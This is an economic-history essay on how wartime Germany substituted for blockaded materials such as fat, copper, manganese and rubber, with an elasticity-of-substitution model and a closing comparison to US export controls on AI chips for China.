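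Even a nourishing substitute did not necessarily give the country more to eat, because potatoes used in bread were no longer available for dinner. The country had more to eat when people ate potatoes that would otherwise have gone to pigs. But pigs turn potatoes into lard, so this choice gave Germans more calories but even less fat.

The authorities regulated bread early. 1914-1918-online's *Food and Nutrition (Germany)* describes how the Federal Council, which represented the German states, set conditions for making it, and how officials tried to respond to angry consumers. They were slower with some other products. According to the Deutsches Reich handbook, "reckless inventors" had done serious damage by mixing good and bad ingredients in artificial butter and other fats, which soon made the whole mixture go off. This wasted some of the little fat Germany had, so the government banned substitutes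 for butter and lard, except margarine and artificial cooking fats.

Shoppers were easy to deceive because they could see and taste a product but could not measure its fat. A powder factory could test nitrocellulose made from wood before loading it into a shell, and would stop buying from a supplier whose product failed. A family that bought a bad fat substitute had already spent its money, and often had nothing better to buy the next week. Manufacturers could therefore profit by copying the look of a food and leaving out the expensive part.

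In his London School of Economics doctoral thesis, *Indigestible, disgusting, and vile*, Slater (2025) partly defends the substitute foods, which historians have often used as anecdotes about German desperation. He asks whether the foods were generally inferior or whether people despised them because of ideas about class and culture. He finds that they helped to keep the home front fed, but also weakened public trust in food regulation and hastened the collapse of morale.

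Both findings are plausible. Margarine and potato bread were nourishing, and a family that refused to eat them would have been hungrier. But the worst products gave people reason to distrust the good ones, and official approval reassured people less after the government had allowed artificial butter that went rancid. Slater's argument is stronger for calories than for fat, because manufacturers could get starch from potatoes, beans and wild plants, but all the fat in substitutes had to come from the same small supply.

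## Copper, manganese and other metals

German engineers had more freedom in replacing metals than fats, because a metal has many uses and each depends on different properties. Copper carries current in a cable, resists seawater in a ship's propeller and grips the inside of a gun barrel when a shell is fired. No available metal could replace it in all three uses, but engineers could choose a different substitute for each, since a cable, for example, does not have to resist seawater.

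### How much copper Germany had

In 1913 Germany used about 260,000 tonnes of copper and produced just over 25,000, according to Helmut Maier's chapter in Vaupel. The electrical industry accounted for 46% of consumption. German output rose to 45,000 tonnes in 1916, but output from 1915 to 1918 totalled only 165,000 tonnes, less than eight months' consumption at the 1913 rate. Germany imported another 23,000 tonnes through neutral neighbours in 1915, and the army seized large stocks in Belgium, northern France and western Russia.

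In May 1915 officials counted 90,000 tonnes of copper in stock, including the copper in alloys. Arms makers needed 100,000 to 120,000 tonnes that year. People in Britain were convinced a copper shortage would eventually force Germany to give in.

The army learned to use much less copper. Its ordnance office took 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a month at first and only 5,000 by the middle of 1917, although factories were making far more munitions. By the end of the war, the largest procurement office needed about an eighth as much copper per finished item as before. These figures are consistent if output roughly quadrupled while total copper use halved.

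### Cables, motors and fireboxes

In a cable, the important property is electrical resistance. A wire of length L and cross-section A has a resistance of

R = r × L / A

where r is the resistivity of the metal. A worse conductor therefore needs a thicker wire. The weight of the wire is its density d times its volume, so for a given length and resistance

weight = d × r × L² / R

Using modern values for pure metals, and setting copper at 1, this gives:

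| Metal | Cross-section needed | Weight needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copper | 1 | 1 |
| Aluminium | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Zinc | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Iron | 5.8 | 5.1 |

Aluminium was a good substitute for copper in overhead lines, where the wire's extra thickness did little harm and its lower weight helped. But nobody had a reliable way to solder or weld aluminium cables, so fitters twisted the ends together or squeezed them into sleeves. The metal also corroded easily.

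Copper was harder to replace in motors, because the windings have to fit into slots in an iron core. In the business year 1916/17 the electrical company Siemens-Schuckert built 1,335 machines with zinc windings. It used 123 tonnes of zinc and saved 93 tonnes of copper, but the machines needed 360 tonnes more iron and were 8% less efficient. The company used only 1.3 tonnes of zinc for each tonne of copper it replaced, less than half of what equal resistance would have required, so the windings probably wasted more electricity as heat. Zinc conductors also changed their crystal structure as current passed through them and often melted. From 1916 manufacturers could get more aluminium, which worked better. AEG built two very large transformers with it.

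Tram companies used iron for the contact wires, which had to withstand rubbing, and aluminium for the cables that fed them. Changing the fittings from brass to iron saved Berlin's largest tram company 25 tonnes of brass a year.

Copper lined the fireboxes of steam locomotives and carried heat from the burning coal to the surrounding water. German builders replaced it with plates of soft, low-carbon steel, a material they already knew from cartridge cases. Steel conducts heat much less well than copper and is more likely to crack as the firebox heats and cools. But American railways had used steel fireboxes successfully for decades, and German builders had had little reason to adopt them while copper was cheap.

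### Shells and cartridge cases

The army and navy used more copper for driving bands than for anything else. A driving band is a ring of soft metal around a shell. Spiral grooves in the gun barrel cut into the band and make the shell spin, which keeps it steady in flight. The band must withstand the hot powder gas and not shear off, but be soft enough to avoid damaging the barrel.

Zinc was soft enough for a shell's driving band, and factories could make it almost as strong as brass by pressing or rolling it at about 120°C. But it melts at 420°C, compared with 1,085°C for copper. Designers solved this by putting a narrow copper ring behind the zinc band to shield it from the gas. This design saved about 80% of the copper.

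Iron bands could stand the heat, but they wore out the barrels. Steelworks and university metallurgists developed an unusually soft iron by depositing it from a solution with an electric current, but they could not fit it into the shell's groove until the last year of the war. Later German research found that shells with these bands flew accurately but wore out guns so quickly that the copper saved was not worth the extra barrels.

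Cartridge cases, which hold the powder, had been brass with 72% copper. A case has to swell when the powder burns, to seal the breech, and then spring back so the gunner can remove it. The substitute was a very pure steel with little carbon, phosphorus or sulphur. Steel artillery cases came into service at the end of 1915, after engineers had redesigned them in several parts. Steel rifle cartridges followed about a year later. They jammed more often than brass ones but were usable.

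Fuzes, the devices that set off the shell, went through more substitutes than any other part. Makers moved from brass to an aluminium alloy with 6% tin, but tin was even scarcer than copper. Next they tried a zinc alloy that Austrian factories already used. It worked well when the zinc was pure, but purity varied between deliveries. They then turned to cast iron, once the steel company Thyssen had found a way to machine it, and finally to soft steel, which required a redesigned fuze body.

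Around 1916, fuzes took 2,100 tonnes of copper a month, and cartridge cases took 4,200 tonnes of brass, which contained about 3,000 tonnes of copper. Together they took as much copper a month as the ordnance office used for all purposes in mid-1917, so these parts must have accounted for much of the saving.

The navy had to be more careful because of seawater. From 1915 it could make submarine crankcases of cast steel without much redesign, since they stayed dry. Steel propellers corroded, which slowed the boats and required more repairs, but the navy fitted them to its newer submarines.

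### Bells, roofs and household metal

Germany had a large reserve of copper in objects already in use, which experts put at a million tonnes or more, almost four years of pre-war consumption. Copper roofs were so common on churches and public buildings that, according to an American report, people suspected the general staff of encouraging them as a hidden reserve. Maier mentions no evidence for this, and it seems unlikely because the army had stored almost nothing else.

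By the start of 1918, smelters had recovered about 91,000 tonnes of copper from boilers, bells and other objects. How much of this came from bells is unclear because the figure combines all sources. Bell bronze is usually about 78% copper and 22% tin. Germany would have had to melt more than 6,000 one-tonne bells a month to meet the ordnance office's mid-1917 needs from bells alone.

The town of Sigmaringen, in south-west Germany, held a ceremony in 1917 when its bells were taken down. The authorities requisitioned bells without historic or artistic value, the tin pipes at the front of church organs and the metal roof of a church dome, according to the teaching materials *Kriegserfahrungen Sigmaringer Bürger im Ersten Weltkrieg (1914 bis 1918)*. Under an order of March 1918, the state expropriated household fittings of copper, brass, aluminium, nickel and tin. German History in Documents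 and Images' *Beschlagnahmung von Metall (1918)* reproduces a poster with instructions to hand them in.

The collections could not be repeated, because each church had only one set of bells, but the substitutes made the old metal last twice as long. At the army's early rate of use, 91,000 tonnes would have lasted less than nine months, and at the 1917 rate about 18 months. Most of the million tonnes was also still in place in 1918, though much of it must have been in cables and machines that the country could not spare.

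### Zinc and aluminium

Zinc was the obvious substitute because Germany had met 72% of its own zinc needs before the war, but output fell from 280,000 tonnes a year to 180,000 by 1918. Foundries had mostly used zinc for ornaments and knew little about its alloys. Barely more than 0.02% of antimony or arsenic made the metal brittle. Other impurities caused finished parts to swell and, after some years, fall to pieces. This slow deterioration mattered less for a fuze fired within months than for a bearing or a machine part.

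Aluminium was more versatile, but Germany had to build a new industry to make it. In 1914 the country had a single smelter, which made about 1,000 tonnes a year, while it used 13,000. The War Ministry had more smelters built from 1915, and by the end of the war they could make 30,000 tonnes a year. Switzerland remained the largest supplier, delivering about 39,000 tonnes between 1915 and 1919.

Germany's aluminium use is uncertain. Maier quotes 74,900 tonnes for 1918, but this looks too high. Even if every new smelter had run at full capacity and Switzerland had sent its average of 8,000 tonnes a year, Germany would have had fewer than 40,000 tonnes.

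Making aluminium at home replaced one import with others. The ore is bauxite, and it takes about four tonnes to make one tonne of metal. Germany had very little of it and before the war had bought most of its supply from France. Its wartime smelters depended largely on deposits in Austria-Hungary. First a chemical works extracts alumina, the oxide of aluminium, from the bauxite. The smelter then dissolves the alumina in a molten salt and splits it with an electric current, using carbon electrodes:

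2Al₂O₃ + 3C → 4Al + 3CO₂

Smelting took at least 20,000 kilowatt-hours a tonne with the equipment of the time. At full capacity the new smelters would have used 600 million kilowatt-hours a year, enough to fix 40,000 tonnes of nitrogen by the cyanamide process. That is more than all the German cyanamide works produced in 1918.

The aluminium was also only about 98% pure, partly because of impurities in the alumina. In 1916 the crankcases of Maybach aircraft engines began to crack because the metal contained too much silicon. The remedy was to make the smelters' electrodes from petroleum coke, which comes from oil, another scarce import.

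### Manganese in steel

Manganese worried the steel industry more than any other material. Emil Schrödter, who managed the German steelmakers' technical association, said in 1915 that nothing else had cost its members so much sleep. Steelmakers needed manganese for two purposes. The first was to clean the molten steel, by removing oxygen and sulphur that would make it brittle:

FeO + Mn → MnO + Fe

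FeS + Mn → MnS + Fe

Steelmakers' second reason for adding manganese was to make the finished steel harder, and a content of 1 to 2% was usually enough. They added it as ferromanganese, an alloy of iron with up to 80% manganese, or as spiegeleisen, which contained 5 to 30%.

Before the war Germany used about 500,000 tonnes of rich manganese ore a year. Russia supplied some 335,000 tonnes and India 125,000, according to Andreas Zilt's chapter in Vaupel. Thyssen part-owned mines in Georgia, then in the Russian Empire, but these were no help once Germany and Russia were at war. German mines produced less than 100,000 tonnes a year, all of it poor ore.

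The industry began by rationing ferromanganese, halving deliveries in the first half of 1915. It then lowered the alloy's manganese content, first to 50% and later to 30%. Furnaces could make the weaker alloy from German ore, but steelworks had to add more of it to get the same result, so the lower content did not in itself save manganese.

For cleaning steel, chemists found other substances that would take up the oxygen. A works in Dortmund used calcium carbide:

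CaC₂ + 3FeO → CaO + 2CO + 3Fe

Carbide could replace some of the manganese in the Thomas process, which blows air through molten iron to make the simpler kinds of steel. The Dortmund works cut its manganese use from 4–6 kilograms per tonne of steel to 2, and by August 1916 seven Thomas works had adopted the method. Krupp used aluminium in a similar way, and others used ferrosilicon, an alloy of iron and silicon. But making all three substitutes took a great deal of electricity, and other war industries needed them too. The cyanamide works, for example, needed carbide. In the slower open-hearth furnaces, which made better steel, the association had still seen no success with the substitutes by October 1916.

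None of these substances could replace manganese as a hardener, so the steelmakers asked the army to accept shells with less of it. The army refused at first, and in the summer of 1915 the specification still called for 1 to 1.4%. The Hindenburg Programme then raised the demand for shells, and in October 1916 the industry warned that it could not keep going for more than six months without a further cut. The army lowered the range to between 0.6 and 1%, and by early 1917 it had set a maximum of 0.6% for field artillery shells. Cutting the manganese content from 1.2 to 0.6% saved 6 kilograms per tonne of steel, more than carbide had saved in Dortmund.

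The army also accepted weaker steel and a field-gun shell that burst into 200 fragments instead of 300. In August 1917 its artillery experts complained that an alarming number of shells were exploding inside the barrel, killing or injuring crews and destroying guns. They blamed companies for missing even the lowered standards. Making more shells from less manganese contributed to these accidents but cannot explain all of them, since the army had also relaxed its inspections.

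Meanwhile the industry turned to poorer sources of manganese. From the spring of 1917, mines near Peine, in northern Germany, sent the Ruhr ore with about 4% manganese. Half of their workers were prisoners of war. Steelworks also dug up old heaps of slag, or smelting waste, in the Siegerland, which contained 8 to 10% manganese. Slag from Donawitz in Austria contained 12%, and monthly deliveries rose from 4,000 to 15,000 tonnes around the end of 1917.

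Zilt concludes that this recycling closed the manganese gap, but he reports that people at the time thought the lower limits for shell steel and the easier specifications had helped most. Their view fits the quantities better. The 15,000 tonnes of Donawitz slag contained at most 1,800 tonnes of manganese, while the rich ore Germany used before the war, at about 50% manganese, had contained more than 20,000 tonnes of manganese a month. The slag was valuable because steelmakers had already reduced their needs so far.

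### Nickel, tin and tungsten

Of these three metals, tin probably came closest to halting production. Before the war Germany used more than 10,000 tonnes a year of bearing metal that was 60 to 80% tin. In mid-1915 it had only 4,500 tonnes of tin left, enough to supply the bearings for seven to nine months if none went to solder or food cans. Bearings support the turning parts of almost every machine, so running out would have affected all of industry.

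Engineers coped by sorting bearings according to speed, load and heat. Lightly loaded bearings could run on zinc alloys. For locomotive bearings, the railways replaced a metal containing 80% tin with a lead alloy containing 10% tin. The trains kept running, though the lead alloy performed about 30% worse.

Nickel makes steel tougher, which is useful in armour and guns. Germany recovered some by replacing its nickel coins with iron ones, and the submarine *Deutschland* brought more from the United States along with rubber. Tungsten keeps a cutting tool hard when red-hot, so a lathe can cut steel much faster. Without it, a factory could still have made shells with carbon-steel tools, but it would have needed more lathes and workers to make as many. A shortage of either metal was therefore more likely to lower quality or slow production than to stop it.

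### Whether metal limited the supply of arms

For a time, the copper supply limited what the army could order. From about the end of 1916 it no longer met the high command's demands, and in April 1917 the authorities set up special commissions to find further ways to save copper in fuzes, cartridge cases and driving bands. By July 1918 the trade expected no shortage for urgent war needs in the foreseeable future. At the beginning of 1919 the state's metal corporation still held about 100,000 tonnes, which would have lasted 20 months at the army's 1917 rate of use.

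Former officials claimed after the war that metal supplies could have lasted beyond 1919. Maier finds that such claims stand up to checking, and the remaining stock supports them, although the officials had an interest in making them while Germans argued bitterly over who was to blame for the defeat. The remaining stock does not prove that Germany had enough copper for all the arms it wanted, since a shortage of steel or powder would also have left copper unused.

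Steel was probably the tighter limit, though not mainly for lack of ore. Output fell from 19 million tonnes in 1913 to 13.2 million in 1915 as the army called up workers and transport broke down. Thyssen's works at Hamborn lost almost half its men and shut down three of its six blast furnaces, which were not all running again until the summer of 1917. Chancerel describes how steel went from the Ruhr to Berlin to be made into shells, which then went back to the Ruhr to be filled with powder. In the autumn of 1916 the railways jammed, and the mines could not deliver enough coal.

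British intelligence made a similar forecast before the next war. In 1939 it concluded that a blockaded Germany could fight for at most 15 to 18 months, largely because it would lack metals such as copper and tin, as Scherner (2018) recounts in *Die Metallmobilisierung im „Dritten Reich“*. But in December 1944 Germany had 452,000 tonnes of copper in stock. Germany had prepared much better than for the first war and had plundered much of Europe, but British intelligence had also underestimated how far a country could reduce its use of a metal.

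### Which replacements lasted

A few substitutes turned out better than the originals. The navy had used bronze tubes with 98% copper in its steam condensers. Some of the pressed brass tubes that replaced them had only 62% copper but lasted longer and did not need a tin coating. Carbon contact strips on trams outlasted aluminium ones and wore the overhead wire less. During the war, German metallurgists also developed a lead bearing metal with small amounts of barium and calcium, which was used in all the country's railway wagons from the mid-1920s.

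Most of the wartime alloys disappeared, sometimes because nobody yet knew how to make them properly. Zinc castings became reliable only after American researchers later showed that the zinc had to be 99.99% pure. Aluminium had a bad name in Germany as a "war metal", partly because people blamed it for the failures of zinc. By 1930 the United States had more than 300,000 miles of aluminium cable, even though it had plenty of copper.

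German manufacturers mostly went back to copper as soon as they could buy it. By August 1920 AEG's cable works in Berlin was using as much as before the war. Brass cost about four times as much as iron, but it was so much easier to work that a brass screw was cheaper than an iron one.

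## Why some inputs could be replaced and others could not

Iron screws were a nuisance but held, and nitric acid made from ammonia was as good as the old kind, but edible fat had hardly any replacement. The table compares eight of Germany's shortages. Its percentages do not all measure the same thing, because the army needed far more nitric acid than in peacetime and because Germany dealt with its copper and manganese shortages mainly by using less.

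| Input | Main response | Supply restored | Time taken | Loss of quality | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitric acid | Made from ammonia | 94% of the army's average need in 1915 | 15 months | None | Farmers, who lost the ammonia |
| Fixed nitrogen | Haber-Bosch and cyanamide plants | 82% of pre-war use, in 1918 | Four years | Little | Farmers and people on rations |
| Sulphur | More German ore | 91% of supply from German sources, early 1918 | Three and a half years | None in the acid | Civilian industry |
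| Glycerine | Made from sugar | Nearly all wartime output from 1916 | About two years | None | People short of sugar |
| Copper | Other metals, less copper per item | 17% of pre-war use from German output, 1916 | One to three years | Varied with the use | Electrical firms, owners of bells and pans |
| Manganese | Less in each tonne of steel | Under a tenth from the best slag | Two and a half years | Weaker shells | Gun crews |
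| Rubber | Doing without, reclaimed rubber | 27% of pre-war supply | Three years for the synthetic | Severe in tyres | Road transport |
| Edible fat | Rationing | 7% of pre-war consumption, on rations | Never replaced | Severe | Townspeople |

Quality held up where chemists had another way to make the same material, but it usually suffered where people had to accept a different material or do without. Someone was worse off in every case, even where the chemistry worked perfectly.

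### Necessary goods and necessary uses

The American economist Mancur Olson would have objected to calling any of these goods essential. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), he asked how Britain, which depended on trade more than any other country, had come through the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine. Even food, which most people thought of as the essential good, has luxury uses in a rich country, and people can give those up first. Olson wrote that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury" (quoted on the economics website VoxEU).

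His reasoning is about the margin, the last unit of a good that people buy. A household stops buying butter when another mark's worth would do it no more good than a mark's worth of soap or coal, so losing that last bit of butter hurts no more than losing the same value of anything else. The harm from doing without a good depends on how much of it is gone and what people can use in its place.

Britain's food supply in the Second World War fits the argument well. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first nine months of the war, but people were eating about as many calories as before. Olson also cites the German ball-bearing industry. In 1943 American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt, which had about half the country's capacity, but German arms production hardly suffered. Many machines had ball bearings where plain ones would do, so manufacturers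 kept the remaining ball bearings for the machines that needed them while builders restored the lost capacity elsewhere.

According to VoxEU, Olson expected substitution to defeat an attack mainly when the economy was wealthy and the enemy had cut off only part of the supply. He gave German fuel in 1944 as a case where substitution failed. Germany had built plants to make oil from coal, but then it lost the Romanian oilfields while Allied bombers were repeatedly hitting the plants. By December, its offensive in the Ardennes depended on capturing Allied fuel.

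Fat in the First World War was closer to this case than to British food. Losing a quarter of their dietary fat would have done Germans little harm, but people on rations lost more than nine-tenths of it.

In *Economic Warfare*, the economic historian Harrison (2023) accepts Olson's account of why economies survive an attack, but stresses that adapting causes heavy losses. A government at war protects its army by moving the losses onto civilians, who also have to make the weapons and grow the food. Civilians can absorb losses for years, but not forever. After the Second World War, British investigators found that losses had been shifted in this way when they compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped bombing. Total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7% short of the others, but arms output fell only 6% short.

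Adapting can also do damage. Germany scattered its aircraft factories to protect them from bombs, and *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (Harrison, 2020) reports German estimates that this reduced the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between the summer of 1943 and early 1944.

None of this refutes Olson, whose argument was about cost from the beginning. But even if "no good is essential," a country can lose a war because doing without a good costs too much or because a substitute arrives too late. Germany's glycol plant, for example, came too late to help the army much, however good its chemistry was.

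### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can take the place of another by the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1% and output stays the same. A common model is

Y = [aX^r + (1 − a)Z^r]^(1/r)

where Y is output, X is the scarce input, Z is everything else, and a is the weight of X in production. The number r determines the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − r).

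If we count each quantity as a fraction of its pre-war level, X, Z and Y all start at 1, and the weight a is X's share of total costs. Suppose a is 0.2 and a blockade cuts X by 90%, to 0.1, while Z stays the same.

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and

Y = 1 / (0.2/0.1 + 0.8) = 1/2.8 ≈ 0.36

Output falls by about 64%. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, and

Y = (0.2 × √0.1 + 0.8)² ≈ 0.75

A blockade cuts output by about 25% when the input is easier to replace, and by two and a half times as much when it is hard to replace.

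At an elasticity of zero, output would fall by the full 90%. A TNT factory is in this situation because the chemical formula fixes how much toluene goes with each tonne of acid.

In the model, X is essential if the elasticity is 1 or less, because output then falls to zero as X runs out. If the elasticity is more than 1, the economy can keep producing without X, though at an elasticity of 2, losing all of it would reduce output by 36%.

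Olson's point about partial shortages also appears in the numbers. At an elasticity of 0.5, losing the first half of X lowers output by only 17%, but losing another 40% of the original supply lowers it by a further 48 percentage points. A country that has coped well with a partial blockade may therefore suffer badly when the enemy closes the remaining gaps.

An input can also be dangerous to lose even if it is a small share of costs. If X makes up only 1% of costs but the elasticity is 0.1, the same 90% cut lowers output by 83%. German steelmakers worried about manganese for this reason. They used only a few kilograms per tonne of steel, but at first they knew of no substitute.

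### Time and slack uses

The model's main weakness here is that it assumes a constant elasticity. In the first weeks after an import stops, the elasticity is close to zero, because factories have machines built for the imported material and army specifications require it. Engineers need months to redesign a part and years to build a new industry.

Copper is the clearest example. By mid-1917 the army was using about half as much of it as at the start of the war, yet munitions output had risen steeply. A planner who assumed that each shell needed a fixed amount of copper would have expected output to halve. Olson criticised the planners of the bombing campaign against Germany for relying on models based on this kind of assumption.

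The elasticity can also fall, because people give up the least important uses first. German factories could stop wasting lubricants without harming their machines, but after that they had to use tar oils that gummed up the bearings.

Substitution becomes easier as engineers learn and harder as the slack runs out. Engineers learned to replace copper faster than the slack ran out, but they could do almost nothing to replace fat, and each cut in the ration took away something more important than the one before.

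A stockpile can cover the shortfall while the elasticity rises. In the worked example, a country with an elasticity of 0.5 today and 2 after two years of building would lose 64% of its output at first and 25% later. It could avoid the worst period if it had enough X in its warehouses. It would need roughly the monthly shortfall multiplied by the months of building, or less if the new plants start up one by one.

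### What the successes had in common

Nearly every successful substitute relied on a process invented before the war. Vaupel finds that German firms could develop and use essentially only those processes that already ran on a semi-industrial scale in 1914 or whose basic design was ready, including the Haber-Bosch process and acetone synthesis.

Britain's experience with acetone supports this. British powder makers also ran short of it in 1915 and 1916, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann solved the problem by using bacteria to turn carbohydrates into acetone and butanol, a method he had been working on since 1910. Bayer had also tested fermentation before the war, but got poor yields and chose chemical synthesis. Both the British and German methods started from peacetime research. Vaupel sensibly concludes that it is worth knowing several ways to make a substance, since an unprofitable one may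 become useful when conditions change.

An existing invention was not enough to replace an input, however. Chemists had known of synthetic tanning agents since 1911, but wartime use mainly exposed their faults. Manufacturers had also known of every wartime rubber substitute before 1914.

Abundant raw materials helped. Ammonia needed air, coal and water, and acetone needed coal and lime, all of which Germany had. Aluminium production was harder to expand because the ore came from abroad. But plentiful raw material did not guarantee much output. Germany had all the gypsum it needed, yet Bayer's plant for making sulphuric acid from it remained an experiment, and the ordinary pyrites mine at Meggen supplied most of the sulphur.

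Existing stocks mattered most where firms had to build a new industry. Saltpetre in warehouses and fertiliser stores supplied the army through most of 1915, and stocks of pyrites gave the sulphur mines time to expand. Copper had the largest reserve, since a million tonnes or more was already in roofs, cables and kettles. Powder makers needed a smaller reserve to switch from cotton to wood pulp because the pulp mills already existed.

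To make up shortages, the government also needed other uses it could take material from. It took nitrogen and sulphur from fertiliser, and copper from electrical firms and households. Diversion worked quickly because the harm came later and fell on other people. The government ranked fertiliser below shells in 1915, but by the turnip winter the fertiliser shortage was contributing to hunger.

The last condition was that the substitute had to copy only a narrow function. Nineteenth-century chemists had synthesized indigo, vanillin and salicylic acid, which are fairly simple molecules, but not morphine or quinine, whose structures they did not yet know. Later chemists made both drugs, but the syntheses took so many steps that nobody used them commercially.

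A material with a complicated structure can still be easy to replace if users need only one or two of its properties. Methyl rubber was good enough for battery cases but not for tyres, and coal tar gave usable lubricants but no edible fat.

A replacement that met all these conditions could still fail because of habit. German slaughterhouses had been pouring most of their animals' blood down the drain, and physiologists recommended eating it as a source of protein. Food makers developed blood bread and blood biscuits, but the authorities dropped the idea because it did not suit German eating habits. Most of the blood went into sausages and animal feed.

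These conditions come from a few cases in one country, and they are easy to find once the outcome is known. They are more useful as a checklist than as a law. An existing process and enough time to expand it seem to have mattered most for new chemical industries, while a narrow function mattered most for substitute materials.

### Where fats and rubber fell short

Germany could not replace its fat imports with a synthetic because nobody had a process for making fats from coal, which it had in abundance. It also had no stock large enough to replace imports of over a million tonnes a year, and fat does not keep for years. Diverting fat from other uses could help little, because the largest use was food, which most needed protecting.

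Potatoes could have replaced much of the energy in fat, as Olson would have pointed out. But potatoes, the usual replacement for fat, were also scarce, especially during the turnip winter, when people needed them most.

Germany had a process for making synthetic rubber, and from 1916 it had cheap acetone made from coal and lime. But the product, methyl rubber, was unsuitable for tyres, and more coal would not have fixed that.

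The stock was also far too small. Bayer opened its wartime plant in 1917, about three years after the blockade began. To cover those years at the pre-war rate, Germany would have needed some 50,000 tonnes of natural rubber, more than ten times what it obtained in the whole war. But the army could manage with very little, so the failure to replace rubber did less military harm than the tonnage suggests.

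### The same coal, workers and trains

German industry was replacing dozens of materials at once, and the replacements competed for the same resources. The analysis so far has instead assumed that each replacement could draw freely on the rest of the economy, so in the model Z stays at 1 while X falls.

Several substitutes depended on calcium carbide. The cyanamide works turned it into fertiliser and ammonia. Chemical firms made acetylene from it, and used the acetylene to make acetone for powder and rubber. Steelworks used carbide to save manganese, and the railways burned acetylene from it in carriage lamps to save oil. Each of these uses made sense, but they all needed carbide from the same electric furnaces, which needed coke, lime and power.

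The total coal supply probably did not limit production of the substitutes. Based on figures from the 1920s, the ammonia and cyanamide that Germany made in 1918 took about 900 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, and its new aluminium smelters would have used another 600 million at full capacity. At roughly a kilogram of coal per kilowatt-hour, this electricity would have required 1.5 million tonnes of coal. Germany had mined about 190 million tonnes of hard coal in 1913. Producing hydrogen for the ammonia and heat for other processes took additional coal, but the substitutes can hardly have used more than a few per cent of the country's supply.

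Coal was hard to mine and deliver to the factories because there were too few miners and the railways were jammed. New plants also needed builders, steel and wagons before they could produce anything, and the Hindenburg Programme required all of these for making shells.

Farms lost the most in this competition. Harrison estimates that the food Germany produced for its people fell from 72 trillion calories in 1913 to 43 trillion in 1917, while imported food fell from 18 trillion to 7 trillion. For a population of 65 million, the total fell from about 3,800 calories per person a day to 2,100. He attributes more than three-quarters of the loss to mobilisation, which is close to Broadberry and Vonyó's estimate. By his own figures, however, the fall in domestic production made up 73% of the loss, and part of that fall came from the lack of imported fertiliser and fodder.

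Harrison points out that the effect of losing one German factory to bombing in the Second World War depended on how the whole economy adjusted, and that nobody has built a model of the German war economy that could calculate it. The same is true of the blockade. But the simple formula gives a rough idea of what happens when several substitutions and the army draw on the same resources. With an elasticity of 2, a 90% cut in X lowered output by 25%. If the other substitutions and the army also take away a fifth of Z, output falls by 39%. Losing an easily replaced input does much more damage when the coal, workers and trains needed to replace it are already in use elsewhere.

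## What can stand in for AI chips when supply is cut

An AI developer uses compute at every stage of its work. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well and can do what the developer wants, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model takes further compute for every answer. Research also takes compute, because engineers test new designs on smaller models before they train a full-sized one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of AI systems that help to build their successors, treats training, running models and experiments as separate uses of compute, and a shortage of compute for any of them can hold up progress.

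The German army had almost used up its saltpetre after 16 months, but using chips does not consume them. A country that can buy no more chips keeps the compute it has until they fail or cost too much to run. Its rivals, however, go on buying. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer whose compute stopped growing would have about a quarter as much as a once-equal rival after one year, and a seventeenth after two. A chip blockade therefore does little harm at first and more each year.

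### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Supply never stopped completely, partly because Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, made weaker versions that the rules allowed. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, relaxed the limits. Its default had been to refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it judges each application separately.

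Chinese companies also bought chips ahead of new restrictions, and smugglers brought in more. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That range is too wide to tell whether smuggling was a minor source of China's chips or one of the main ones.

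Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them, and often legal. A company could send its data to a foreign data centre and get the trained model back over the internet. From November 2023 exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world, but a data centre with other owners could buy the chips and rent them out. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a report that the firm Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, for the Chinese internet group Alibaba.

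A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant, according to BIS (2026), to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on shipping chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. It also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

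Britain put similar pressure on Germany's neutral neighbours from 1915, and it too needed years to close the gaps in its blockade. The American rule came four years after the first controls, so Chinese developers had time to train several generations of models on rented chips.

The rule seems to have affected the rental market quickly. Data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index that The Business Times quotes. Lost Chinese demand could have caused this 7% fall, but so could new supply, and a few weeks of prices are not enough to tell which.

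### Chips made in China

China's best-known replacement for Nvidia's chips is Huawei's Ascend series. The chips' main manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, because the Netherlands bars their only maker from selling them to China. SMIC instead uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass costs money and adds a chance of a defect, so fewer of the finished chips work.

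In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's newest AI chips, meaning the share that work, was close to 40%, up from 20% a year earlier. That alone would have doubled output from the same amount of silicon. Even so, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If the middle estimate for smuggling is right, smugglers had brought in almost three-quarters as many the year before, and most of those were probably better than Huawei's.

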